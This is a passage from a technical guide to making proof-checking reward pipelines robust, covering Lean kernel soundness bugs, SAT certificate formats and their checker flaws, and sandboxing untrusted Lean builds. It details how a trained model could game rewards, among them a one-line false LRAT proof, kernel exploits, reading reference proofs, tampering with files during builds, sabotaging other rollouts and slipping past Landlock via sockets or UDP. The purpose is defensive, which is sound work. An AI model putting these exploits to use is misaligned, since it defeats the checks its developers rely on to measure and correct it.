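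|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July 2026) | Whether the value of an opaque definition contained stray variables | Patrick Hulin, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Arguments to certain unused parameters of nested inductive types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | Whether a universe level could simplify to that of `Prop` | Not stated |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | Whether a user's names clashed with the kernel's own names for nested types | Not stated |
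| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Whether cached equalities gave consistent answers | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Whether a term had a proper type before the kernel treated it as ordinary data | Selsam, with internal models |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Whether a 32-bit count of references to an object in memory had overflowed | Selsam, with internal models |

Six of these bugs were in the kernel. The seventh was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. Exploiting it required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) also list a soundness fix in the module system, which brings the total to eight in about a month. AI models helped people find at least five of them.

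Kumar's bug was more useful to an attacker than Hulin's. Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) explain that Hulin's bug required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where such a program already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. Kumar's bug could also be exploited through exported proofs, and was discovered through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) advise anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to upgrade.

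According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), triggering Selsam's three bugs takes deliberately constructed input, not ordinary source code. The bugs therefore pose little risk to people who only compile their own work, but the same is not true for a reward pipeline. An OpenAI agent has already turned the caching bug into two distinct exploits. None of the trained provers described earlier needed a kernel bug, but the searches show that models can find one when asked.

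Besides repairing bugs directly, the developers have made the kernel type-check the recursors it generates and confirm that each computation rule produces a result of the right type. This should catch some future mistakes in the code for inductive types before anyone can turn them into a proof of False. Another safeguard is the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite for checkers. Its page *Checker "official"* lists the official kernel's results on valid and invalid proofs, including forged inductive declarations and awkward universe levels. A developer comparing checkers can look up how each handles known attacks, but a checker with a clean score may still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has added to the suite.

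### Whether too much sits in the kernel

Kumar's bug prompted Paulson to write *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) on his blog, Machine Logic. Paulson objects that systems with proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel, including complicated machinery, such as nested inductive types, that other systems build outside it. He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and may find a monstrous one tomorrow.

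Isabelle's main logic supports inductive types, including mutually dependent and infinitely branching ones, without building them into the kernel. As Berghofer and Wenzel's *Inductive datatypes in HOL* describes, a package outside the kernel constructs each new type from concepts the logic already has, and the kernel checks the construction like any other proof. If the package makes a mistake, the proof fails and no false theorem results. In Lean, the kernel handles inductive types itself, so a mistake in that code can make every statement provable.

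Lean's defenders can reply that its kernel leaves out more than Paulson's title suggests. Lean translates recursive functions into uses of recursors before they reach the kernel, so the kernel needs no separate termination analysis, as Lean's *Inductive Types* chapter explains. Rocq's kernel does have such an analysis, which has caused soundness bugs. But Lean's approach moves much of the complexity to the code that generates recursors, where several of the recent bugs occurred.

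Another reply is that a larger kernel is faster. Lean 3 reduced nested and mutual types to simpler ones outside the kernel, and Lean 4 moved this work inside for performance. Users of Lean and Rocq also want to evaluate programs within proofs, which HOL Light's kernel barely supports. Evaluating them outside the kernel would require justifying each step of a computation separately, and a system that saved its proofs would have to store all those steps.

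These replies explain why Lean's kernel grew, but they don't show that each addition was worth the risk. Paulson's argument is strongest for nested types, since Lean 3 managed without them in the kernel and had a clean record. It is weaker for fast arithmetic, because proofs with large numbers would become impractical if the kernel had to count in successors.

A developer who has settled on Lean can still act on the complaint by limiting what submissions may use. Few solutions to competition problems need a new inductive type, so the pipeline could check the library's inductive types once with the full kernel and reject submissions that declare new ones, unless a task requires them. This would have blocked Kumar's exploit and the one that created a faulty recursor. It would also reject some valid submissions, since Lean treats even simple record types as inductive.

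### What a proof of the kernel adds

Testing shows only that a kernel handles the inputs someone thought to try. Carneiro points out that this is a poor way to find soundness bugs, because they tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. A correctness proof covers all inputs, at least for the parts of the kernel that have been verified.

Carneiro's Lean4Lean project has produced the checker lean4lean and a partial proof that it is correct. On a laptop, the checker took 59 minutes to check all of Mathlib and its supporting libraries, compared with 45 minutes for the official kernel. Lean4lean doesn't support native evaluation, because compiled code can behave differently from the definition given to the kernel. Carneiro calls native evaluation "unsound by design" and notes that Mathlib avoids it.

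The proof covers four central functions. One infers types, two simplify terms and one decides equality. For type inference, it shows that if the function returns a type for a term, the term has that type under the rules of the logic, including the rule for functions in the worked example above.

While working on the proof, Carneiro couldn't show that one of the kernel's shortcuts was correct, which led him to a soundness bug that no test had caught. To save time, the kernel stores a number with each expression to record which of its variables are still unbound. The number had only 20 bits, and when it overflowed, the program printed an error message and continued with the value 0. The kernel then treated a deeply nested expression as if it had no unbound variables. This made universes 0 and 1 equal, which breaks the logic.

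Lean's developers changed the code so that an overflow stops the program. That prevents the exploit, but the proof still relies on an assumption about the stored number that is false for the definition Lean's logic sees. Other parts of the proof are also incomplete:

- **New declarations.** The proof treats the library of existing definitions and theorems as fixed. It doesn't yet cover the function that adds to it, and no one can use the kernel without that function.
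- **Inductive types and projections.** lean4lean checks them, but Carneiro has not proved that it does so correctly. Projections extract one field from a structured value.
- **Some facts about the logic.** The proof assumes, for instance, that all the types of a term are equal to one another. Carneiro believed he had proved this in his 2019 master's thesis, but later found an error.

The recent bugs appeared where the proof has gaps. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that lean4lean also had Kumar's bug because it handles inductive types with a port of the official code. Even the finished part of the proof might not have ruled out the caching bug. It establishes that terms are equal whenever the checker reports them equal, and the cached answers were probably correct in that sense. The damage came from inconsistent answers during recursor construction,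 which the proof does not cover.

MetaRocq, a similar project for Rocq, makes the opposite trade-off, with a more complete proof but a checker that lacks features Rocq's own standard library needs. Candle, a verified version of HOL Light by Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Sewell, does better on both counts, partly because HOL Light's logic is much simpler. Candle's correctness theorem covers the machine code that runs, because it is built on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Fully verified checkers are already practical for solver proofs, whose formats are even simpler.

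No such proof removes all need for trust. A proof about lean4lean's source code doesn't cover the Lean compiler or the runtime, and an overflowing reference count in the runtime was one of the ways to prove False in August. Candle's theorem also covers levels below the source code, but it still assumes that the processor behaves as its mathematical model describes. Another proof assistant, HOL4, checked the theorem, so a bug in HOL4 could in principle have hidden a mistake.

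Relying on a checker also means trusting its logic. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Carneiro's thesis showed that Lean 3's logic is consistent if standard set theory is consistent together with some additional infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals. This result doesn't directly apply to Lean 4 because of the changes to nested types and structures. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* explains that if a theorem says something never happens, for example that a program never reaches a forbidden state, consistency is enough to make the theorem true. For other theorems the logic has to be sound, which is a stronger condition.

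## Choosing certificate formats that are simple to check

Much of the code in Lean's kernel supports Lean's expressive logic, and a developer who chooses Lean has to accept that code. Many training tasks, such as colouring a graph or showing that some constraints have no solution, need a far less expressive logic. For these tasks, the developer can choose the certificate format, which largely determines how complicated the checker has to be.

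### Programs that return evidence

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate, or witness, with every answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a checker that takes the input, the output and the certificate, and accepts only if the certificate proves that the output is right for that input. As with Lean's tactics, the program that found the answer can be complicated or even contain bugs.

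One example is testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices can be coloured with two colours so that the ends of every edge differ. An ordinary program returns only yes or no. A certifying program returns the colouring with a yes, and the checker looks at each edge once to confirm that its ends have different colours. With a no, the program returns a cycle that has an odd number of edges. Colours would have to alternate around such a cycle, so the starting point would need both colours. The checker confirms that the edges exist, form a cycle and are odd in number.

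McConnell and colleagues also want it to be easy to understand why a valid witness proves the answer. To trust an answer that a graph has no two-colouring, the user only needs to see that an odd cycle rules one out. The converse, that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, takes longer to prove, but the user can ignore it. If it were false, the checker would reject some correct answers for lack of a witness but would never accept a wrong one.

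A checker may reject because the answer is wrong, or because the answer is right but the witness is wrong. The user discards the answer in both cases, as would a reward script that fails closed. McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory algorithms course. Under the de Bruijn criterion, proof assistants should likewise produce proofs that a simple program can check.

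### Proofs that no solution exists

The most developed certificate formats come from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of literals (true-or-false variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. If the formula has a solution, that solution serves as the certificate, but a formula with no solution needs a different kind of certificate.

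SAT proofs rely on unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the clause is called a unit clause, and its last literal must be true. Setting that literal to true may create more unit clauses, which are handled the same way. The process stops when no unit clauses remain or when every literal in some clause is false, which is called a conflict.

To show that a new clause follows from the formula, a checker assumes that all the clause's literals are false and propagates. If it reaches a conflict, the clause must hold. A proof adds such clauses one by one until it can add the empty clause, which has no literals and can't be true, so the formula has no solution.

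The most widely used format, DRAT, lists the clauses that the solver added and deleted, in order. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016) explain in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* that its designers wanted it to be easy for solvers to produce. This makes checking harder, because the checker has to find the clauses that propagate, and a single step may involve thousands of them. To avoid scanning the whole formula each time, DRAT checkers maintain special indexes, which add code that has to be correct.

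Cruz-Filipe and colleagues introduced LRAT so that proof checkers don't have to search for unit clauses. Every clause in an LRAT proof has a number, and each new clause comes with a list of hints. The hints are the numbers of the clauses that become unit, in order, followed by the number of the clause whose literals are all false.

| | DRAT | LRAT |
|---|---|---|
| A new clause comes with | Its literals | A number, its literals and hints |
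| Finding the clauses that propagate | The checker searches for them | The certificate lists them |
| Deleting a clause | The proof repeats its literals, in any order | The proof gives its number |

Both formats also allow RAT steps. Each adds a clause that may not follow from the formula but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. To check a RAT step, the checker picks a literal in the new clause and runs a propagation test against every clause that contains its negation. LRAT lists those clauses too, with separate hints for each.

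### A proof in two lines

Take two variables, x and y, and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. not x or y
3. x or not y
4. not x or not y

Each clause rules out one of the four possible assignments, so no solution exists. LRAT files use numbers for variables, a minus sign for negation and a 0 to end each list. With 1 for x and 2 for y, the whole proof is:

`5 2 0 1 2 0`

`6 0 5 3 4 0`

The first line adds clause 5, "y", with hints 1 and 2. The second line adds clause 6, the empty clause, with hints 5, 3 and 4.

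| New clause | Hint | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| 5: y | (start) | Assumes that y is false |
| | 1 | "x or y" makes x true |
| | 2 | Both literals of "not x or y" are false, so it accepts clause 5 |
| 6: empty | (start) | Has nothing to assume |
| | 5 | "y" makes y true |
| | 3 | "x or not y" makes x true |
| | 4 | Both literals of "not x or not y" are false, so it accepts the proof |

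If hint 3 is dropped, the second line reads `6 0 5 4 0`. Clause 5 makes y true, clause 4 then makes x false, and the hints run out without a conflict, so the checker rejects the proof. The formula still has no solution and still contains clause 3, but an LRAT checker doesn't search for that clause as a DRAT checker would. If hint 5 is dropped instead, the check fails sooner, because clause 3 then has two undecided literals and forces nothing.

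### Mistakes in simple checkers

Even this short procedure can be implemented incorrectly. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents write formally verified checkers for several kinds of solver and compared them with existing tools, including lrat-check, an unverified LRAT checker that comes with the popular DRAT checker DRAT-trim. lrat-check accepted an empty clause whose hints never reached a conflict. For example, clauses 1 and 2 above are both satisfied when y is true. But given only those two clauses and the one-line proof `3 0 0`, which adds the empty clause with no hints, lrat-check reported the proof as verified. A policy that found this line might be able to adapt it to every formula in its training set.

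| Tool | What went unchecked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | Whether the hints for the empty clause reached a conflict | Accepted a false proof |
| lrat-trim 0.2.0 | Whether a clause used as a hint was true in every case, like "x or not x" | Accepted a false proof |
| DRAT-trim | Whether a number with a leading zero was an ordinary decimal number | Accepted a false proof |
| Sundance, a solver | Whether an assumption was still in force | Produced a valid proof about the wrong problem |

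The bug in lrat-trim shows how a format rule can miss a case. LRAT requires proofs to list the literals of each new clause in sorted order, partly so that the checker can easily detect a variable next to its negation. In Philipp's example, the clause "x or not x" was part of the original formula, so the rule did not cover it, and lrat-trim treated the clause as if it forced a value.

DRAT-trim's logic was sound in the case Philipp found, but its parser misread the formula. It treated numbers with a leading zero as octal, so it read −010 as −8. A formula that required variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false then looked contradictory.

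Sundance ignored commands that withdraw an assumption. Given a file that assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption and then assumed x = 2, it proved that x can't be both. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof, because it was valid for the problem Sundance had passed on. To prevent this, the checker has to read the problem from the original file, not from the solver's version.

These findings come from a single-author preprint, and no human reviewed the agents' code, but the examples are small enough to check by hand. Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November 2026. Within three days, lrat-trim's maintainer confirmed that the bug was in the released version but not the development version. The report on DRAT-trim had received no answer by then. Someone had already reported the lrat-check bug and proposed a fix.

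### How far a verified checker's guarantee reaches

LRAT checking is simple enough that several teams have proved their checkers correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two such checkers, one in Rocq and one in ACL2, another theorem prover. They proved that whenever the Rocq checker accepts a certificate for a formula, the formula has no solution, even if an attacker or a trained policy wrote the certificate.

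Speed depended heavily on the implementation. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues ran both checkers on one part of a large computer proof about Pythagorean triples. The Rocq checker took 8 minutes and 25 seconds, while the ACL2 checker checked all 68,667 added clauses in less than 9 seconds, almost as fast as DRAT-trim.

*Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* (Tan, Heule and Myreen, 2023) identifies three steps between a verified algorithm and the running program that earlier projects had left unverified. A code generator turns the algorithm into source code, someone adds a parser and file handling, and a compiler produces the machine code. The paper's checker, cake_lpr, is verified through all three steps using CakeML, the language with a verified compiler that Candle also uses. It accepts LRAT proofs and an extension called LPR, which allows shorter proofs for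 some hard problems.

CakePB offers nearly the same guarantee for proofs that use arithmetic. It works with inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, so "x or not y" becomes x + (1 − y) ≥ 1. This suits solvers that count, solve equations or exploit symmetries, which are techniques that DRAT handles poorly. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) explains that the solver writes its proof in a convenient format, and an unverified program called VeriPB translates it into a stricter one. CakePB then checks the translation against the original formula.

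CakePB's theorem covers its x64 machine code. If the program prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", then the input file exists and contains a correctly formatted formula that has no solution. The theorem assumes that the processor and file system behave as CakeML's models describe. If CakePB runs out of memory, it reports an error and gives no verdict.

The reward script still has to read that verdict correctly. When VeriPB succeeds, it prints "s VERIFIED UNSATISFIABLE", which begins with CakePB's whole message. A script that searches the combined output for the shorter message would accept proofs that only VeriPB, the unverified translator, had passed. A safe script checks that CakePB's own output is exactly the expected line. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), in which AI agents write SAT solvers, tells the agents that a proof counts only if VeriPB and then CakePB report success.

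Philipp's project had a related problem in an early version of the LRAT checker. If someone swapped the commands for reporting acceptance and rejection, the program printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. It still passed verification because the theorem did not cover the printed verdict. Philipp extended the theorem to cover the choice of verdict, but the few lines that print it remain trusted code.

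Such a strong guarantee makes checking slower. In Philipp's tests, cake_lpr took about eight times as long as the new checker, which matched the speed of the unverified lrat-trim on a single processor thread. But users of the new checker have to trust the ordinary Rust compiler, while cake_lpr needs no trusted compiler. The tests ran on one laptop that was also doing other work, so the ratios are rough.

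Checking inside a proof assistant can be much slower. *PBLean* (2026) describes a tool that turns proofs in VeriPB's format into Lean theorems. On one graph problem, it took about 200 seconds, while CakePB took less than one. The extra time is worthwhile when the result must serve as a lemma in a larger Lean proof, but computing a reward usually requires only the verdict. Lean's own tactic for bit-vector problems relies on native evaluation, so it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

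### How the SAT Competition checks proofs

A certificate format that is easy to check is useful only if solvers can produce the certificates. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* page explains that the annual contest has required certificates from solvers in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013. The organisers later dropped an older format, resolution proofs, because nobody wanted to submit them. Resolution proofs are easy to check, but they were too complicated for solvers to produce and took up too much space.

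Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues write in *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving* that proofs have been mandatory in the main track of the SAT Competition since 2016. The organisers used cake_lpr to validate them in 2020. Under the current rules, in the competition's *Output Format*, each solver writes its proof to a file, which dpr-trim, gratgen or veripb processes for a verified checker, depending on the format. DRAT is still in use, but the verified checker now decides whether to accept the proof, instead of an unverified program that reads DRAT. If the program that processes the file makes a mistake, the verified checker should reject the result.

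### Moving work into the certificate

A developer can apply the same rule to a reward by having the model or an untrusted converter supply as much detail as possible, so that the checker does only what is needed to confirm it.

CakePB's format requires propagation steps to list the constraints that propagate, in order, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. Anders and colleagues note that the checker can process each ordinary deduction or deletion in time proportional to its length. Only the more powerful steps, which play a role like RAT steps, may require a pass over all the stored constraints. These limits on checking time also make it harder for a short submission to tie up the checker.

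A converter can safely offer conveniences in the certificate format, but in the final checker they are more code that could accept something false. VeriPB, for example, lets solvers delete a constraint by writing it out, or refer to constraints by counting back from the latest one, while CakePB requires the exact number of the constraint. Many DRAT checkers are more lenient still, and silently add certain clauses that the solver left out. The exact grammar also needs to be written down. Philipp's two LRAT checkers differed in input syntax in six ways until the project adopted a single grammar for both.

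A checker shouldn't support features that none of the training tasks need, because a rule that is sound in one setting may be unsound in another. RAT steps are sound for plain SAT problems, but they can prove false results when the literals stand for statements about arithmetic or other theories. Philipp therefore left them out of the format for such problems and allowed new symbols only through explicit definitions.

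Cruz-Filipe and colleagues point out that their converter might produce a valid proof from an invalid one. This isn't a problem for the competition, or for someone who only wants to know whether the formula has a solution, but in training the model would be rewarded for the converter's work. In the extreme case, the converter solves the problem alone and the model learns to submit almost nothing. A developer can limit this by letting the converter add hints but not new clauses, and by testing how often the converter succeeds with an empty submission.

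### Longer certificates and more rejections

Detailed certificates take up space. A few runs in the 2014 competition produced proofs of more than 100 gigabytes. In *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) report that the largest are now approaching a terabyte, and that certificates grow exponentially in the worst case unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers doubt. A language model's own proofs will be much shorter, but writing out hints that a converter can compute would still be wasted effort.

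Some of these difficulties have eased. In 2016, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that solvers would need much more time and memory to write LRAT directly, and used DRAT-trim to produce it instead. The solver CaDiCaL now writes LRAT directly, and Philipp used its output as test data. For very large proofs, Tan and colleagues designed a format that lets separate runs of cake_lpr check different parts, with a theorem that covers the combined result.

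A strict format also causes more false rejections. Philipp's agents added certificates to clingo, a solver for logic programs, and ran it 16,015 times across 100 combinations of settings. In 322 runs the solver wrote no proof because the format did not support the settings, and another 31 runs produced no valid proof, for a total failure rate of about 2%. With the default settings, only 9 of 3,530 runs failed, so a developer who controls the solver can avoid most of these failures.

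A correctness theorem usually doesn't protect against a checker rejecting valid certificates. The theorem for Philipp's LRAT checker guarantees that a formula has no solution if the checker accepts its certificate, so a checker that rejected everything would satisfy it too. The developer therefore also needs a set of valid certificates that the checker must accept, covering every kind of step the model or converter is likely to use.

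## Building untrusted submissions in a sandbox

A checker can read an LRAT certificate without running anything the model wrote, because the certificate is only data. But a Lean submission is source code, and Lean has to build it, running whatever code it contains, before another program can check the proof as data.

### Why building a proof runs its author's code

Building a Lean submission can run code that the submission contains. Tactics are Lean programs, and a file can define a new tactic and use it in the next command, at which point Lean runs the tactic's code to construct the proof. The `#eval` command evaluates an expression as soon as Lean reaches it, and an `initialize` block runs when another file imports the one that contains it. Macros only rewrite syntax, but the rewritten text can include commands like these. The code has the permissions of the user who started the build,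 so it can read and change that user's files and start other programs.

The Lean Language Reference warns that building a determined attacker's library without protection can compromise the system, "after which no further meaningful checks are possible". A developer can't switch off the features that allow this, because honest proofs need them to run tactics. Searching the text for dangerous commands is also unreliable, since a file can add its own syntax.

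Tools that check only the finished build can't stop a submission from changing files while it compiles. *SafeVerify*, for example, compares a compiled submission with a trusted target file. Its documentation suggests compiling in a sandbox because the tool doesn't check for such changes. In *Can Lean REPL/LeanInteract be sandboxed?*, Voss (2025) asked how to isolate Lean code written by a language model, and Sebastian Ullrich replied that Mathlib's automated tests use a tool called landrun.

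### What needs protection

| Target | What a submission could do | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge file, which fixes the theorem to prove | Replace the theorem with an easier one | Keep the trusted copy where the build can't write |
| Lean installation and compiled library | Change Lean or a definition for later builds | Make both read-only |
| Checker program | Replace it with one that accepts everything | Keep it outside the sandbox |
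| Reward channel | Write its own verdict | Compute the verdict in a separate process |
| Other rollouts | Copy their proofs or make them fail | Give each rollout its own files and processes |
| Reference proofs and passwords | Read them | Keep them off the machine |

A submission can cheat by reading files as well as by overwriting them. Some training sets include a reference proof for each theorem. If that proof is on the machine that runs the build, a submission could load it during the build and pass it to the kernel. The proof is valid, so every later check would accept it, and the model would earn a reward for finding the file.

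### How comparator isolates the build

The Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean, built Comparator to judge Lean proofs from untrusted authors. The developer using it writes the theorem in a challenge file, and the untrusted author submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, exports them as plain data, and checks that data outside the sandbox.

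The tool's documentation, *Comparator*, tells users not to compile the solution beforehand, because its code could alter the challenge file. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, argued that this requirement guards against hacking too sophisticated for current AI and almost all Lean users. Henrik Böving, who developed comparator, replied that he could think of more sophisticated attacks. Rute's advice is reasonable for the person he was addressing, who checks his own AI-assisted proofs. But it is a poor basis for a reward, because AI models have since helped find bugs in Lean's kernel, which is much harder than overwriting a file.

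The sandbox comes from landrun, a command-line program that uses a Linux security feature called Landlock. A process normally has all the rights of the user who started it, and Landlock lets the process give some of them up. As Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock*, the process first lists the kinds of action to forbid, such as writing files or opening network connections. It then adds exceptions for particular directories or ports and applies the rules to itself. Linux then enforces the rules on that process and everything it starts, and none of them can remove the rules. Landrun sets up these rules and then starts the command that the user wants to confine.

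During the build, comparator lets the submission read the whole file system. The submission can write only to `/dev`, where Linux keeps its device files, and to the project's `.lake` directory, where Lean's build tool puts its output. The export runs in a separate sandbox, where it can write only to `/dev`.

Comparator's documentation says that users must not run it as a privileged user such as root, who is exempt from most of Linux's ordinary file permissions. It doesn't explain why, but Landlock's limits suggest some reasons. Landlock can't yet stop a process from changing a file's permissions, so ordinary permissions have to do that. They also have to protect private files, because comparator lets the build read everything the user can read. Salaün adds that a privileged process can use Landlock without the setting that stops programs from gaining extra rights, and calls this risky. Docker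 runs programs as root by default, so developers who use containers should check which user runs comparator.

Because the `.lake` directory is writable, a submission might start a background process that outlives the build and replaces the compiled solution before comparator exports it. In its security notes for lean-eval, a benchmark that uses comparator, leanprover (the GitHub organisation for Lean's own projects) calls this attack "structurally impossible". It bases this on a test in May 2026, in which landrun blocked all attempts to start a shell and several other system programs.

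This conclusion seems too strong. The submission could still start Lean, which can run other programs, and the landrun option used for `.lake` also allows executing files there. The damage would be limited, since comparator would still compare the replaced file's theorem with the challenge and check its proof. But it is safer to stop every process in the sandbox before exporting than to rely on a list of programs that the submission can't start.

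### Known gaps in Landlock and landrun

The recommended command for comparator starts it through systemd, Linux's service manager, with UNIX sockets forbidden, a restriction that landrun doesn't provide. Programs on the same machine use these sockets to exchange messages, and many sockets have a name in the file system. In *landlock*, a set of proposed changes to Linux, Noack (2026) calls the lack of control over named sockets a "surprising gap". If a service outside the sandbox runs commands on request, a confined process could connect to its socket and have it run a command without the sandbox's restrictions.

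Comparator's documentation says that Linux 7.1 will fix the problem, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page for that version lists the new right that controls these connections. But upgrading Linux may not be enough. Landlock restricts only the kinds of action that a program lists, so landrun has to list these connections too. Zouuup's *Landrun* describes support for Landlock's features only up to version 5, and the socket restriction arrived in version 9. Developers should therefore keep the systemd restriction until a test shows that their version of landrun blocks these connections.

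Network access has a similar gap. On Linux 6.7 or later, landrun by default blocks TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, but it doesn't block UDP, which carries most internet name lookups and can carry other data. A submission with network access could ask an outside solver for the proof. Landlock has been able to restrict UDP since version 10, but landrun lists this as a future feature. A simpler solution is to run the build in a network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own network, and give that network no outside connection.

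The sandbox can also fail to start without anyone noticing. Landrun's optional best-effort mode applies whatever restrictions the machine supports, and an old version of Linux supports none. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach for ordinary applications because partial protection is better than none, but it is the wrong choice for a reward because a build that should have failed runs unprotected. Comparator also includes a stand-in for landrun, for development on other systems. *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, the documentation of a tool for grading Lean homework, warns that this stand-in provides no sandboxing.

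### Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

Landlock restricts a process, but the process still directly calls the host's Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel bug could let the submission escape the sandbox. Other methods separate the process from the kernel more, but they usually take longer to start.

| Method | What separates the submission from the host | Rough start-up time |
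|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Rules on files and network use; shared Linux kernel | Milliseconds |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network; shared Linux kernel | Tenths of a second |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A program that handles most of the submission's requests to Linux | Tenths of a second |
| Micro virtual machine, such as Firecracker | Its own Linux kernel on virtual hardware | Tenths of a second to a few seconds |

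The times are only orders of magnitude for a system image that is already on the machine, and they depend heavily on the configuration.

Containers are convenient for packaging a fixed version of Lean and Mathlib, and the developer can discard one after each build. But they rely on namespaces, which Salaün says were not designed for access control and are complex enough to cause security problems of their own. gVisor greatly reduces the submission's direct contact with the host's kernel, but it slows file operations, and a build that imports Mathlib opens thousands of files. A micro virtual machine usually provides the strongest isolation of the four. It needs access to the processor's virtualisation features, which some shared computing clusters don't offer.

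A developer can combine these methods. For example, landrun can run inside a container or virtual machine, so a submission that escapes landrun is still confined.

Starting a virtual machine for each proof adds relatively little time, because checking a Lean proof is already slow. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) compares two checking systems on 10,000 proofs, each with 64 workers. The faster one, Kimina Lean Server, took 0.164 seconds per proof. If this is the total time divided by the number of proofs, each worker spent about ten seconds on a proof, so an extra second to start a virtual machine would add about 10%. Loading Mathlib again in each new sandbox could add far more.

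### Persistent workers and leftover state

Kimina Lean Server avoids that overhead by keeping a pool of Lean processes running. As *AXLE* (2026) explains, the server also caches each file's processed header, the opening lines that import libraries. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reusing an imported Mathlib saved about ten seconds per check. Reloading Mathlib every time would therefore roughly double the time per check, given the ten seconds of work estimated above, although the two figures come from different systems.

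Honest submissions seldom interfere with each other in such a pool. A worker starts each one from the same saved environment, which contains the definitions and theorems Lean has loaded. Adding a theorem creates a new version of the environment without changing the saved one. But code that runs during elaboration shares the worker's memory, so it may alter the saved environment or other data that the next submission uses. It can also leave behind changed files or background processes.

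According to Vamshi and Yang, Kimina returns the success status, error messages and any use of `sorry` for each proof. All of this comes from the process that ran the submission's code, so code that takes control of the process can also falsely report success.

Training could even reward a rollout for sabotaging others. As calculated earlier, an accepted rollout gets an adjusted reward of about +2.6 when it is the only one of eight to pass, but only about +1.0 when half the group passes. A submission that breaks its worker after passing could therefore gain by making later submissions from its group fail. A shared worker makes this possible, though none of the trained provers described earlier did it.

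Several systems use fast workers for feedback and a fresh build for the final decision. *LeanFlow* (2026) presents a system for translating mathematics into Lean that reuses cached environments to test edits but accepts a file or project only after a standard build. Tan used Kimina to guide a proof search and required a fresh verification of the finished result. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover for olympiad-level problems in which any search worker can handle any request, because each request contains everything needed to rebuild the proof state. This makes the system easy to scale, but it doesn't clear what earlier code left in a worker's memory. When the search finds a proof, Aristotle writes it to a self-contained file and runs Lean on it again.

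The same division works for a reward. A persistent pool rejects most bad submissions, and only those that pass go to a clean sandbox. With the rough figures above, a clean build takes about 20 seconds. The average worker time per rollout rises by one second, or about 10%, if 5% of rollouts reach the sandbox, and roughly doubles if half do. The method therefore adds much more time as the model improves and more of its submissions pass.

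The clean build catches false acceptances from a corrupted worker but not false rejections, because rejected submissions never reach it. The developer can limit false rejections by restarting workers often and rechecking a sample of rejected proofs in a clean sandbox. The pool also needs its own sandbox, since it runs the same untrusted code.

### A bug beneath a verified program

A bug found in April 2026 shows why a sandbox is necessary even when the Lean code looks safe. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The agents had proved that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

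In the post's experiment, a Claude agent was asked to look for bugs in the library after the theorems and documentation had been removed, so that it wouldn't know the code was verified. After more than 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the library's Lean code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime.

The bug was in the function that reserves memory for arrays of bytes. For an array of *n* bytes, the function reserves *n* + 24, where the extra 24 are for bookkeeping. The sum has to fit in 64 bits, so a total of 2⁶⁴ wraps around to 0. For the largest possible request, the result is:

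(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes, but the program then requested up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of data. Data that didn't fit overwrote the memory after it, an error called a heap overflow. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

The theorems about lean-zip were still true. Like Carneiro's proof about lean4lean, they don't cover the C++ code that manages memory, so that code remains in the trusted computing base.

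A five-line Lean program that used only ordinary file operations could also trigger the overflow, so a submission could corrupt memory in the process that builds it. In a persistent worker, the damage could affect the next submission. The post doesn't show how to turn the overflow into a false proof.

The post's claim that every Lean proof assumes the runtime is correct is slightly too strong. Comparator and lean4lean depend on the runtime because they are Lean programs. nanoda is written in Rust, so it can check an exported proof without Lean's runtime, though exporting the proof still requires that runtime.

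### A procedure for each rollout

These steps apply to the clean build that decides the reward:

1. **Start clean.** Create a new workspace from trusted files and copy in only the model's submission. Delete the workspace after the build.
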